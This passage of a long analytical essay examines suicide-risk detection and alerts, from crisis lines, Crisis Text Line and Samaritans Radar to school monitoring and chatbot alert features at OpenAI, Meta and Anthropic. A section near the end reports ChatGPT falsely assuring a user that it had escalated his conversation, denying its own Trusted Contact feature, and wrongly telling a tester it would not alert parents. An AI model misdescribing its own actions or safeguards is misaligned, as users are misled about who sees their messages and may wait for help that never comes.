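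The harms are easier to describe than to count. Leigh and colleagues gathered 210 survey responses and interviewed 26 people who had been through mental-health crises. Participants to whom a crisis line had sent emergency responders described police violence, discrimination, forced medication, involuntary hospital stays, and physical and sexual assault. Afterwards, some had more intense suicidal thoughts, lost their jobs or fell out with their families. In *We don't talk about these things*, a study of Asian American veterans, one man felt comfortable talking to the person on the crisis line but disliked that they sent police to his house. In a survey reported by Mad in America, one respondent said they would never call any hotline again, even Trans Lifeline.

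Leigh and colleagues also show how callers adapt their answers to questions about risk. One participant always begins by denying that they are a danger to themselves, even when actively suicidal, and then tries to convey just enough danger to keep the operator from hanging up. A classifier trained on such conversations would learn from false answers about suicide risk.

These accounts show that serious harm happens, but not how often. The sample was small, and people with bad experiences had more reason to take part. The survey also could not include anyone who died because they received no help.

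### Ranking texters by risk

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, has used machine learning on texters' messages since at least 2017. Its software analyses new texters' opening messages while they wait and moves those who seem most at risk to the front of the queue. The charity's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, and that the service could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

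The service reports the 86% without a false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the model's positive predictive value. The model was trained on conversations that counsellors had afterwards tagged as concerning suicide, so the 86% probably measures agreement with counsellors, who could be wrong about who was in danger.

A moderately accurate model may still be useful for ranking a queue. A false alarm makes other people wait somewhat longer, which matters much less than a mistaken police visit, and the person flagged talks to a human either way. Misses are more worrying. If 30 of every 1,000 texters were at imminent risk, a model with 86% sensitivity would leave about four of them in the ordinary queue, and on a busy night they might wait longer than they would have without ranking. danah boyd (2022), one of the charity's founding board members, writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*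 that opening messages do not always predict need and that the signals can be biased. boyd still concluded that answering people in order of arrival at busy times would be worse, because minutes matter during an attempt.

People decide whether to send help. According to Crisis Text Line (2020), a counsellor asks every texter about suicidal thoughts. If the texter has them, the counsellor asks whether they have a plan, the means to carry it out and an intention to act within 24 to 48 hours. The counsellor tries to agree on a safety plan with the texter, such as putting the means in another room. If this fails, a clinically trained supervisor can use the texter's phone number and carrier to find the right 911 centre.

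The charity reported such rescues in 0.82% of conversations in 2020, or about 28 a day. Other figures on the same page imply a rate below 0.4%, so both numbers need some caution. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) is more consistent. It classes 3% of conversations as involving imminent risk and reports that counsellors de-escalated 69% of these, which leaves about 0.9% of all conversations needing emergency services. "De-escalated" describes how the conversation ended, and the report gives no data on how these texters were a week later.

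### From counselling records to customer service

Crisis Text Line had to store conversations so that counsellors could hand them over to each other. In boyd's account, each use of the stored messages made the next one easier to justify. Supervisors reviewed conversations to help counsellors improve. The charity then used them to train new volunteers, and boyd thought it would have been unethical not to. It also used them to improve the queue ranking, and gave vetted researchers limited access to versions with identifying details removed.

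The next recipient was Loris, a for-profit company that Crisis Text Line's founder started with the board's permission. The charity kept a significant share in it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns* reports that Loris pledged to pass on some of its profits, and that the two organisations had the same chief executive for more than a year. Loris was originally meant to teach people outside the charity to handle difficult conversations, but it went on to sell software that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood and choose a reply. BBC News' *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes Loris's claim that the insight at the core of its AI came from analysing nearly 200 million messages.

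Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it within days. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity maintained that the data had been anonymised and secure, and said it had asked Loris to delete the data it held. Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

Crisis Text Line had legal permission to share data with Loris, since its first automatic reply pointed every texter to the terms of service. But boyd had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read the terms, and later called the decision to share the data wrong. The privacy group EPIC had earlier supported the charity's work on scrubbed data for academic research, but EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use was unethical however thoroughly the charity had removed personal details.

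Contextual integrity explains why many people agreed. A texter who learns that their conversation helped to train volunteers may not mind, because the purpose is still to help people in crisis. Selling customer service software is a different purpose, and removing names does not change that. The breach required neither a classifier nor a call to the police, because the organisation had already stored the conversations and was short of money. A company that runs crisis detection in chatbots could likewise collect sensitive conversations for a good reason and later find other uses for them.

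### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans launched Radar, a free tool for Twitter. It scanned the posts of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "I hate myself", and emailed the subscriber a link to any post that matched. Samaritans wanted to give subscribers a second chance to notice a friend in distress, but did not tell the people whose posts Radar scanned.

Many people with mental-health problems objected at once. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) describes fears that users would have to censor themselves, and that a stalker could subscribe and learn when someone was most vulnerable. At first only organisations could ask Samaritans to exclude their posts. After the complaints, Samaritans let individuals ask too, but still included anyone who did not. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later, closed it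 permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, disagreed in a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reprints in full. The regulator pointed out that Radar stored flagged posts and a running count of flags against each person's Twitter identity. It added that an email from a respected suicide charity carried more weight than the post, and that people would not reasonably expect their posts to trigger one. It concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law.

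The letter also mentions media reports that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 mistaken alerts for every correct one. The source of that figure is unclear, but one would expect a low percentage from matching phrases across a large population. The regulator noted that most of Radar's testers were connected to the project and many were enthusiastic about it, which may be why Samaritans did not foresee the objections.

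Prothro's *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* proposes that the software still detect posts but first contact the person who wrote them and offer a helpline, emergency services or a message to someone they trust. It would inform a psychiatrist only if the person had agreed beforehand. This would remove the danger from stalkers, and a false alarm would do little harm. The proposal would do less for someone who ignores the offer, and Radar was meant to reach people whose friends had missed their posts.

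### Facebook's detection system

Facebook began testing software to find suicidal posts in the United States in March 2017 and extended it to most other countries that November. A classifier scored posts and the comments under them, because a friend's comment, such as "Are you OK?", can be more revealing than the post. High-scoring posts went to trained reviewers, who could show the user crisis resources or, if the danger seemed imminent, contact local emergency services. Facebook did not use the software in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the processing of health information. Users elsewhere could not opt out.

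Facebook said in November 2017 that its proactive detection had led to more than 100 checks by emergency services in a month. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the previous year. Neither announcement reported how many alarms were false, how many people were taken to hospital against their will, or what happened to anyone afterwards.

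Mason Marks, a law professor, criticised this silence in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019). Marks wrote that health privacy law and research ethics rules cover predictions that doctors and researchers make from medical records, but mostly don't cover predictions that companies make from people's online behaviour. A company can keep its method secret and need not show that it is safe or effective. Mistakes could bring armed police to someone's door or lead to an unnecessary hospital admission. The argument largely applies to chatbot companies too, although their users have often chosen to confide in the software.

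### Monitoring of pupils' accounts

American schools have put similar software on the accounts and devices they give to pupils. Gaggle scans school email, documents and chats, and its staff review flagged items before alerting the school. GoGuardian checks web browsing and searches, and one of its products looks specifically for signs that a pupil may be suicidal. Pupils cannot easily avoid either, because they need the accounts for schoolwork.

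In 2025, the Associated Press obtained some of the best data on false alarms through a public records request. Gaggle flagged nearly 1,200 incidents over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 of those non-issues came from homework. About a third of the alerts were therefore worth attention, a far higher share than reported for Radar, but Gaggle also looks for violence, drugs and nudity, so the two are not directly comparable. Gaggle's alerts had also already passed human review, which evidently does not prevent false alarms from student essays or fiction.

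Alerts can have severe consequences. The same investigation reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, had led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations or hospital stays, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in great danger, but the figures do not show how many. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after the software flagged a violent joke she had made in a chat with friends, and she spent a night in custody. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring said that police had contacted at least one pupil because of it. That figure does not show how often alerts lead to police contact.

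RAND researchers interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report on school monitoring software. Some staff said the software had identified at-risk pupils they would otherwise have missed. But RAND found too little evidence to judge how accurate the software is or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Gaggle has advertised a count of the lives it says it has saved, which is correct only if every child counted would have died without an alert.

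### Why the records cannot settle whether intervention works

Counsellors send help to the callers they believe are in the most danger, so a higher death rate among these callers would not show that the intervention harmed them. Feeling better a week later would not show that it helped either, because people tend to call when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. Facebook's and Gaggle's counts have the same weakness, and neither company has published outcomes for similar people it left alone.

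Researchers could study the effects of sending help by comparing what happened to callers of different 988 centres. When two centres serve similar callers but one sends help far more readily, some people receive an intervention only because of which centre answered their call. The national back-up centres are especially promising for this comparison because they sent help without consent to 19% of imminent-risk callers, compared with 25% at the other centres. However, callers who reach the back-up centres may differ in other ways.

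The available data are probably enough for at least a rough answer. Suppose 3.5% of people at high risk would die by suicide within a couple of years, in line with Litman's estimate, and intervening without consent cut this to 2.5%. With the usual statistical settings, a fair comparison would need about 4,600 people who received the intervention and as many who did not. The centres in Drapeau's analysis reported more than 23,000 such interventions. A comparison between centres would need many more callers, because most people at imminent risk would be treated the same way at either centre.

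To study deaths among callers, researchers would have to match callers with death records, so they would need the callers' identities. A line like Samaritans NYC could not supply them, and 988 would have to disclose the details of people who called in confidence. Most deaths would have little to do with how the call ended, and a study of deaths alone would miss assaults, lost jobs and callers who never rang again.

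## Records from deployed chatbots and their alert systems

AI companies hold much of the information that crisis lines lack. They have the full text of each conversation, can usually connect it to an account, and can see whether the user came back the next day. They could use this to measure how many people in danger their systems miss, how many false alarms the systems raise, and what users do after an alert. They have mostly published estimates of how often people mention suicide and descriptions of how alerts are meant to work. The maker of one therapy app went further and audited 20,000 real conversations.

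### Counting users who talk about suicide

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent came from analysing conversations, not from counting alerts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, studied a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5. The company also estimated that about 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed a potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The figures for suicidal planning and emotional attachment can't be added together because some users probably belong to both groups.

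ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users in September 2026, so the same rate would now mean about 1.5 million people a week.

A company can estimate how many of its users are in danger without finding out which ones. It needs a sample of conversations large enough to include some rare cases, and it can remove names before anyone reads the text. An alert system has to score every conversation and link each score to an account, which intrudes much more on users' privacy.

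In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company had some reason to expect such signs. In 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to help them manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had a mental-health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died.

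While OpenAI did not search conversations for signs of illness, users were protected from having employees read them for that purpose. But OpenAI still stored the conversations, so users bore much of the privacy risk without any protection in return. By November 2025, the company was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

### An audit of real conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* has six authors, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, the maker of the therapy chatbot Ash. Ash has two layers of protection against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot itself is supposed to detect danger and give the user crisis resources, such as the 988 number. A separate classifier, trained on real conversations, checks for risk.

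To find out what these layers missed, the researchers drew 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A language model assessed each session four times, and clinicians then read the sessions that it had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments needed for the judge to flag a session | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
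| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Sessions the classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Sessions left for clinicians to read | 276 | 68 |
| Sessions where clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed sessions in which Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier therefore missed at least 80 sessions, but Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but didn't mention a hotline. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user later reported in feedback that the urge had gone. Counting the second and third replies as failures is strict, since some clinicians might consider them better than a phone number. The method is also lenient, because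 any reply with a crisis number counts as a success even if the user ignored it.

*Beyond Simulations* reports the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 flagged sessions. That rate is low partly because the 800 include hundreds of sessions where clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 sessions with confirmed risk that the classifier had missed, Ash failed in 3.75%.

In a second check, which is more useful for judging the system as a whole, clinicians reviewed 600 random sessions without knowing what the software had decided. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged those six sessions and five others, which gives it a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

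Six cases are far too few to show that the system rarely misses anyone. The study's confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity extends down to 54%. *Beyond Simulations* also calculates that Ash failed to address a risk in at most 0.5% of all sessions. But only about 1% of sessions contained any such risk, so the data do not rule out that Ash failed in as many as half of those sessions.

Applied to the 20,000 sessions, the same 1% implies that about 200 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the classifier missed 80 of these, it caught roughly 60%. The true share might be as high as 80% or much lower than 60%, because the estimate rests on few cases. Ash's users still nearly always got a crisis number because the chatbot made up for the classifier's misses. A service that relied on a similar classifier to decide when to alert someone would not have that backup.

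The audit gives less information about false alarms. Clinicians did not read the 456 flagged sessions that the classifier had also detected, so nobody knows how many of those detections were mistaken. Of the 344 sessions they did read, 77% contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A larger share of the judge's flags would be wrong on a general chatbot, where such content is rarer. With the same accuracy and a prevalence of 0.15%, only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

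One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, the classifier had nothing to detect. A system could recognise the danger only by remembering an earlier explanation of the code.

For the audit, clinicians read several hundred private therapy conversations, and the published article quotes a user's feedback about wanting to self-harm. Nobody could have measured what the detector missed without such reading. A company that promises never to let staff see conversations would have to check its detector another way or ask some users for permission to read theirs.

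### Staff who supervised a whole trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College had staff supervise all the conversations, rather than a random sample, in their trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built (Heinz et al., 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). The researchers assigned 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Staff checked Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety, for example after someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

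Fifteen safety interventions amount to about one for every seven people in the treatment group, although one person may have had several. That is a lot for a sample that excluded anyone actively suicidal at the start. It suggests that a therapy service cannot assume people will stay safe after a single screening on arrival.

Participants spent more than six hours with Therabot on average, so staff supervised over 600 hours of use and intervened 28 times. A clinic could do this for a few hundred patients who had agreed to it, but a company could not do it for a general chatbot with a billion users. Participants' symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list, but this result may not hold for the same chatbot without clinicians supervising it.

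### A banner that nobody else sees

Anthropic chose a much lighter response for Claude. In December 2025, the company described a small model that scans the current conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the model detects any, a banner appears with ways to call or message a helpline in the user's country. ThroughLine, a company that keeps a directory of helplines, supplies the contacts.

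The classifier also reacts to fiction that centres on suicide. This would be a serious fault if the system alerted a relative, but a novelist can ignore a banner. The system doesn't have to distinguish a character's despair from the author's, which is difficult, and a mistake reveals nothing to anyone outside the conversation. The banner can't do much for a person who closes it, or who already knows the number and does not want to call.

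### Why OpenAI treats teenagers differently

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged that safety, freedom and privacy conflict, and explained how the company would choose between them. Altman (2025) argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, and said OpenAI was developing features to keep them private even from its own employees. As with legal privilege, there would be exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and people might review the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life.

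Altman gave considerable weight to adults' freedom. He said that by default ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide, but that it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies that way. For teenagers, OpenAI would put safety first and refuse to discuss suicide even in creative writing. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

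Therapists also treat minors differently from adults. But in the earlier Massachusetts survey, a quarter of students said they would sometimes go without care if their parents might find out, so this policy will probably deter some of the people it is meant to protect.

The policy also affects adults' privacy, because OpenAI has to work out who is under 18. Its software predicts a user's age from signals such as when they are active and what they talk about. If the age is unclear, OpenAI treats the user as a teenager. It may also ask for identification in some cases or countries, which Altman called a privacy compromise for adults but a worthwhile one.

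### How the alerts are supposed to work

OpenAI's first alert system followed later that month. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* presented it as a way to tell parents when something might be seriously wrong. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts, which requires the teenager's permission. If automated systems detect possible signs of serious self-harm, trained reviewers look at the conversation. They may then alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification.

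OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents cannot read their teenager's conversations and that either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), reviewers share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cases where it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. These alerts were not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In September, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders.

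Adults got their own version in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first, and suggests how to begin.
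3. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour.
4. If they agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short notice with a link to advice on how to talk about it.

The notice sent to a trusted contact gives only a general reason and includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives a sample notice, which says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and that the system may have misunderstood. It also tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. The same help page promises that no conversation goes to human review unless the user has received the warning, though this presumably covers only reviews for Trusted Contact, since OpenAI may also have people review threats to others.

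Warning the user first is the most unusual part of the design. It lets someone who dislikes the idea of a surprise message speak to their friend themselves. People in crisis also learn from it that a stranger is about to read what they wrote, and some will close the app or claim they were joking. A therapist who decides to call a relative, by contrast, can explain why and see how the client reacts.

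In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (July 2026), Meta announced alerts for parents who supervise their child's Instagram account, initially in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. A dedicated AI system looks for clear references to self-harm in chats with Meta AI, including subtly worded ones. A person reviews every flagged chat while Meta improves the software. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

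| | OpenAI's parental alerts | Trusted Contact | Meta's parental alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The teenager agrees to link accounts | The user chooses a contact, who must accept | A parent uses Instagram's supervision tools |
| Recipient | The linked parent or guardian | One adult the user named | The supervising parent |
| Content of the notice | The general concern, without access to the chat | The general concern and advice, without any of the chat | A warning that the chat suggests risk, with advice |
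| Doubtful cases | OpenAI prefers a mistaken alert to silence | Reviewers notify if the chat "may indicate" serious danger | Meta alerts the parent |
| Who reads the chat | Trained reviewers | Trained reviewers, after ChatGPT has warned the user | Reviewers, who check every flagged chat |

Trusted Contact fits best with contextual integrity. The user agrees to the new flow of information while calm and chooses who will receive it. Having strangers read the conversation is the condition for using the feature, but the user has not agreed to that in quite the same way.

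Human reviewers in these systems apply different standards. A reviewer who forwards every ambiguous case to parents will remove only obvious mistakes, such as song lyrics or homework. This catches more teenagers in danger but gives parents more false alarms, and the reviewer still reads every chat. Meta considers this the right place to start. Under the rule for alert thresholds, Meta would be right if a needless message to a parent does little harm, which depends heavily on the parent.

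Meta also plans to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that a user, adult or teenager, is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and alerted emergency services more than 19,000 times in the year before the announcement. That total includes no conversations with Meta AI, and Meta does not report how often responders found someone in danger. Users may also expect more privacy when talking to a chatbot than when posting for friends, so the public's experience with alerts about posts is a poor guide to how people will react to alerts about chatbot conversations.

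ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets adults choose someone, such as a sister or friend, to be alerted in a crisis. With Meta AI, an adult in crisis may eventually get a visit from emergency responders they did not choose. Trusted Contact doesn't help people who never set it up, who probably include many of the most isolated users. Emergency services could reach them, but would also put them at risk of the police encounters and forced admissions that callers to crisis lines have described.

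### Whether parents get the alerts

Between July and September 2026, researchers at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested OpenAI's parental alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two sets of tests. In the first, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and posed as teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves or had an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about these problems from the first few exchanges. They received no alerts.

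The second set of tests used older accounts and ran for weeks. Two accounts registered to 13-year-olds received a total of four alerts. Two came before OpenAI launched its special mode for teenagers in August, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of the relevant tests. Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not repeat them when the tester kept talking about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

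The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. OpenAI disputed the tests. A spokesperson said that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early (凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026, a Chinese account of a Reuters story). The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the necessary three hours and others for longer. It also found failures "well beyond that window" (Fowler, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026).

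These failures are worrying, but the evidence for the institute's explanation is weak. Testers had already sent hundreds of messages from the older accounts, which gave the system many more chances to react. The new accounts also used the free version of ChatGPT, while the accounts that received alerts after the launch were at least partly on paid plans. The institute did not publish how many new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. If only two or three had, the absence of alerts would be weak evidence about how the system treats a first disclosure. A better experiment would send ordinary homework questions from half the accounts and sad ones from the other half for a few weeks, then send the same explicit disclosure from every account.

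If the institute is right, the system would miss the teenagers for whom an alert might be most useful, since a parent is less likely to know about a crisis that has just begun. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for teenagers' average use. At that rate, a teenager who talked only about the crisis would need at least four days to match the length of the institute's longest test.

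One of the test characters also shows why sending no alert can be the right result. "Amara", 14, lives with an abusive father and writes that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, but a thoughtful reviewer might have hesitated to send one. A teacher or an aunt could be a safer recipient, but Trusted Contact is only for adults, and the parental alerts go to whoever linked the account.

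The institute had more favourable results from apps designed for teenagers' mental health, where it reports that explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. This cannot be true of every such app, because Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers five therapy apps and rates a popular one an unacceptable risk. But the institute's results show that a company with fewer users can alert a parent quickly if it makes this part of the service from the start.

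Alerts also don't help if the system classifies a teenager as an adult. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning puberty, middle-school homework and eventually being 13. ChatGPT adjusted its replies to suit a 13-year-old but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The company was thus using signs of age in conversations without giving these users the protection that was supposed to justify that use.

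Some readers may discount these results because the Youth AI Safety Institute campaigns for OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The institute also takes money from makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, which could bias it in either direction. It gave OpenAI a draft to check and published the company's objection, which makes the basic observations more credible. It did not measure how closely its raters agreed or test how often alerts are false.

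### What ChatGPT does before anyone is alerted

The institute sent the same 201 messages before and after the launch of the teenage mode. Psychiatrists had judged that each message needed a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Among replies to messages about suicide and self-harm, the share that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, so the new mode may not have caused these changes.

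Before the launch, almost every reply to these messages contained at least one question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% contained a question. This is a loss for privacy as well as safety, since asking a question is less intrusive than storing records or sending an alert.

ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD that did not need them. One such suggestion does no harm, but even the mildest response can become less useful when a system overuses it. A teenager who gets a hotline number whenever they mention trouble concentrating may stop reading it.

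In another test, a user described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. The institute treats this as a safety failure. Yet deleting the disclosures is roughly what people asked for in the privacy survey by Kwesi and colleagues, where deletion was the most popular control. A company could resolve part of the conflict by deleting such details from what ChatGPT uses in later chats but still finishing any review already under way, as long as it tells the user.

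### Chatbots that misdescribe their own safeguards

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is hard to find. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked colleagues who used ChatGPT whether they had heard of it, and none had received a notice. Another colleague then opened a new account. ChatGPT did not mention the feature during setup, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted. The colleague was using voice mode, where Trusted Contact does not yet work. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature in writing to someone who seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts.

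By then it may be too late for the feature to help much. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally every user would be offered it before an emergency. People in support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had independently asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they often believe they are a burden to others. Not wanting to be a burden was also the most common reason for using AI in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, so people who most need a contact may be especially reluctant to name one.

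ChatGPT has given users false information about its own alerts. In May 2025, a Canadian user named Allan Brooks, who had come out of weeks of delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged, asked it to report the episode to OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, by former OpenAI employee Adler (2025), describes how ChatGPT falsely assured Brooks that it was escalating the conversation and that his distress had triggered an internal flag. The Youth AI Safety Institute recorded the opposite error when ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact parents, even though the account was linked to a parent and had alerts switched on.

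All three errors matter for consent. Most users will ask the chatbot who can see their messages rather than search a company's help pages. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT after hearing that it will not contact their parents has not meaningfully consented to an alert. Someone who believes that a person at OpenAI has already seen their message may wait for help instead of calling for it. Companies could correct much of this by having the chatbot give a fixed, accurate answer about alerts, based on the account's settings.

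### The people who read the conversations

Each alert system relies on people to correct the software. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that is assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material. One worker, Sarah, used to feel that the job amounted to reading people's diaries.

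Simple arithmetic makes this believable. If a company had 50 full-time reviewers who spent five minutes on each conversation, they could read about 24,000 a week. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week talk explicitly about suicidal plans or intent, so the reviewers could read about 2% of those people's conversations. Meeting a target of under an hour would be harder still, because the company would need enough staff at night and in many languages.

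A long delay also weakens the case for human review. Reading a private conversation may be justified if it prevents a death or spares a family a mistaken alert. If the reviewer opens it three days later, the user loses just as much confidentiality and probably gains very little. Making alerts optional limits how many conversations are read, because reviewers need only those of users who have a contact. A plan like Meta's to alert emergency services about any user has no such limit, so its reviewers will depend much more on how well the software ranks conversations by urgency.

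### Uptake, alerts and outcomes

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. There seem to be no public figures on how many alerts OpenAI or Meta has sent about chatbot conversations, how many were mistaken, or how long reviewers took. The Youth AI Safety Institute also found no feature-level safety data that parents or researchers could use to check what OpenAI said at the launch.

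OpenAI evidently can track what users do after an intervention. According to 凤凰网, it reported in October 2026 that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. It could publish similar figures for Trusted Contact, such as how many users leave after the warning, how many remove their contact, and how many never mention suicide again. The last figure would be hard to interpret, because those users could have recovered or learned to keep quiet.

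A week after an alert, the company could ask the contacts whether they had reached the user, whether the concern was real, and whether the conversation had gone well. Their answers would give the first estimate of how often these alerts are right, without anyone reading more of the user's messages. Asking the user the same questions would be at least as important, because a contact may think a visit went well when the user has decided never to confide in ChatGPT again.

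## Four cases in which an alert was missing or was sent

Because AI companies publish little about outcomes, much of the public argument about alerts relies on a few cases that reached the press or the courts. Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine each died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT, and nobody received an alert about either. OpenAI suspended the account of a teenager in British Columbia without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. Anthropic reported a woman in Florida to the police, and deputies arrested her. Many of the details come from lawsuits, an arrest report or a bereaved parent, and no court has tested them.

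### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg was 29 and had left her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington in 2024. That autumn she complained to her parents of anxiety and poor sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was calling it depression. She died in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her therapist did not know she was suicidal, and that neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things were. Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with "Harry", a therapist persona played by ChatGPT.

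Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times in August 2025 that Rottenberg told both parents in December that she was suicidal, but assured them that they need not worry. An alert that month would have repeated what they had just heard, but one in January might have alerted them that the danger had not passed.

ChatGPT had more information than anyone else. According to Reiley's essay, Rottenberg had told it that she was having suicidal thoughts and hiding them from her therapist. It encouraged her to get help and recommended the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she ever called. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. OpenAI had no system for making that connection when Rottenberg died.

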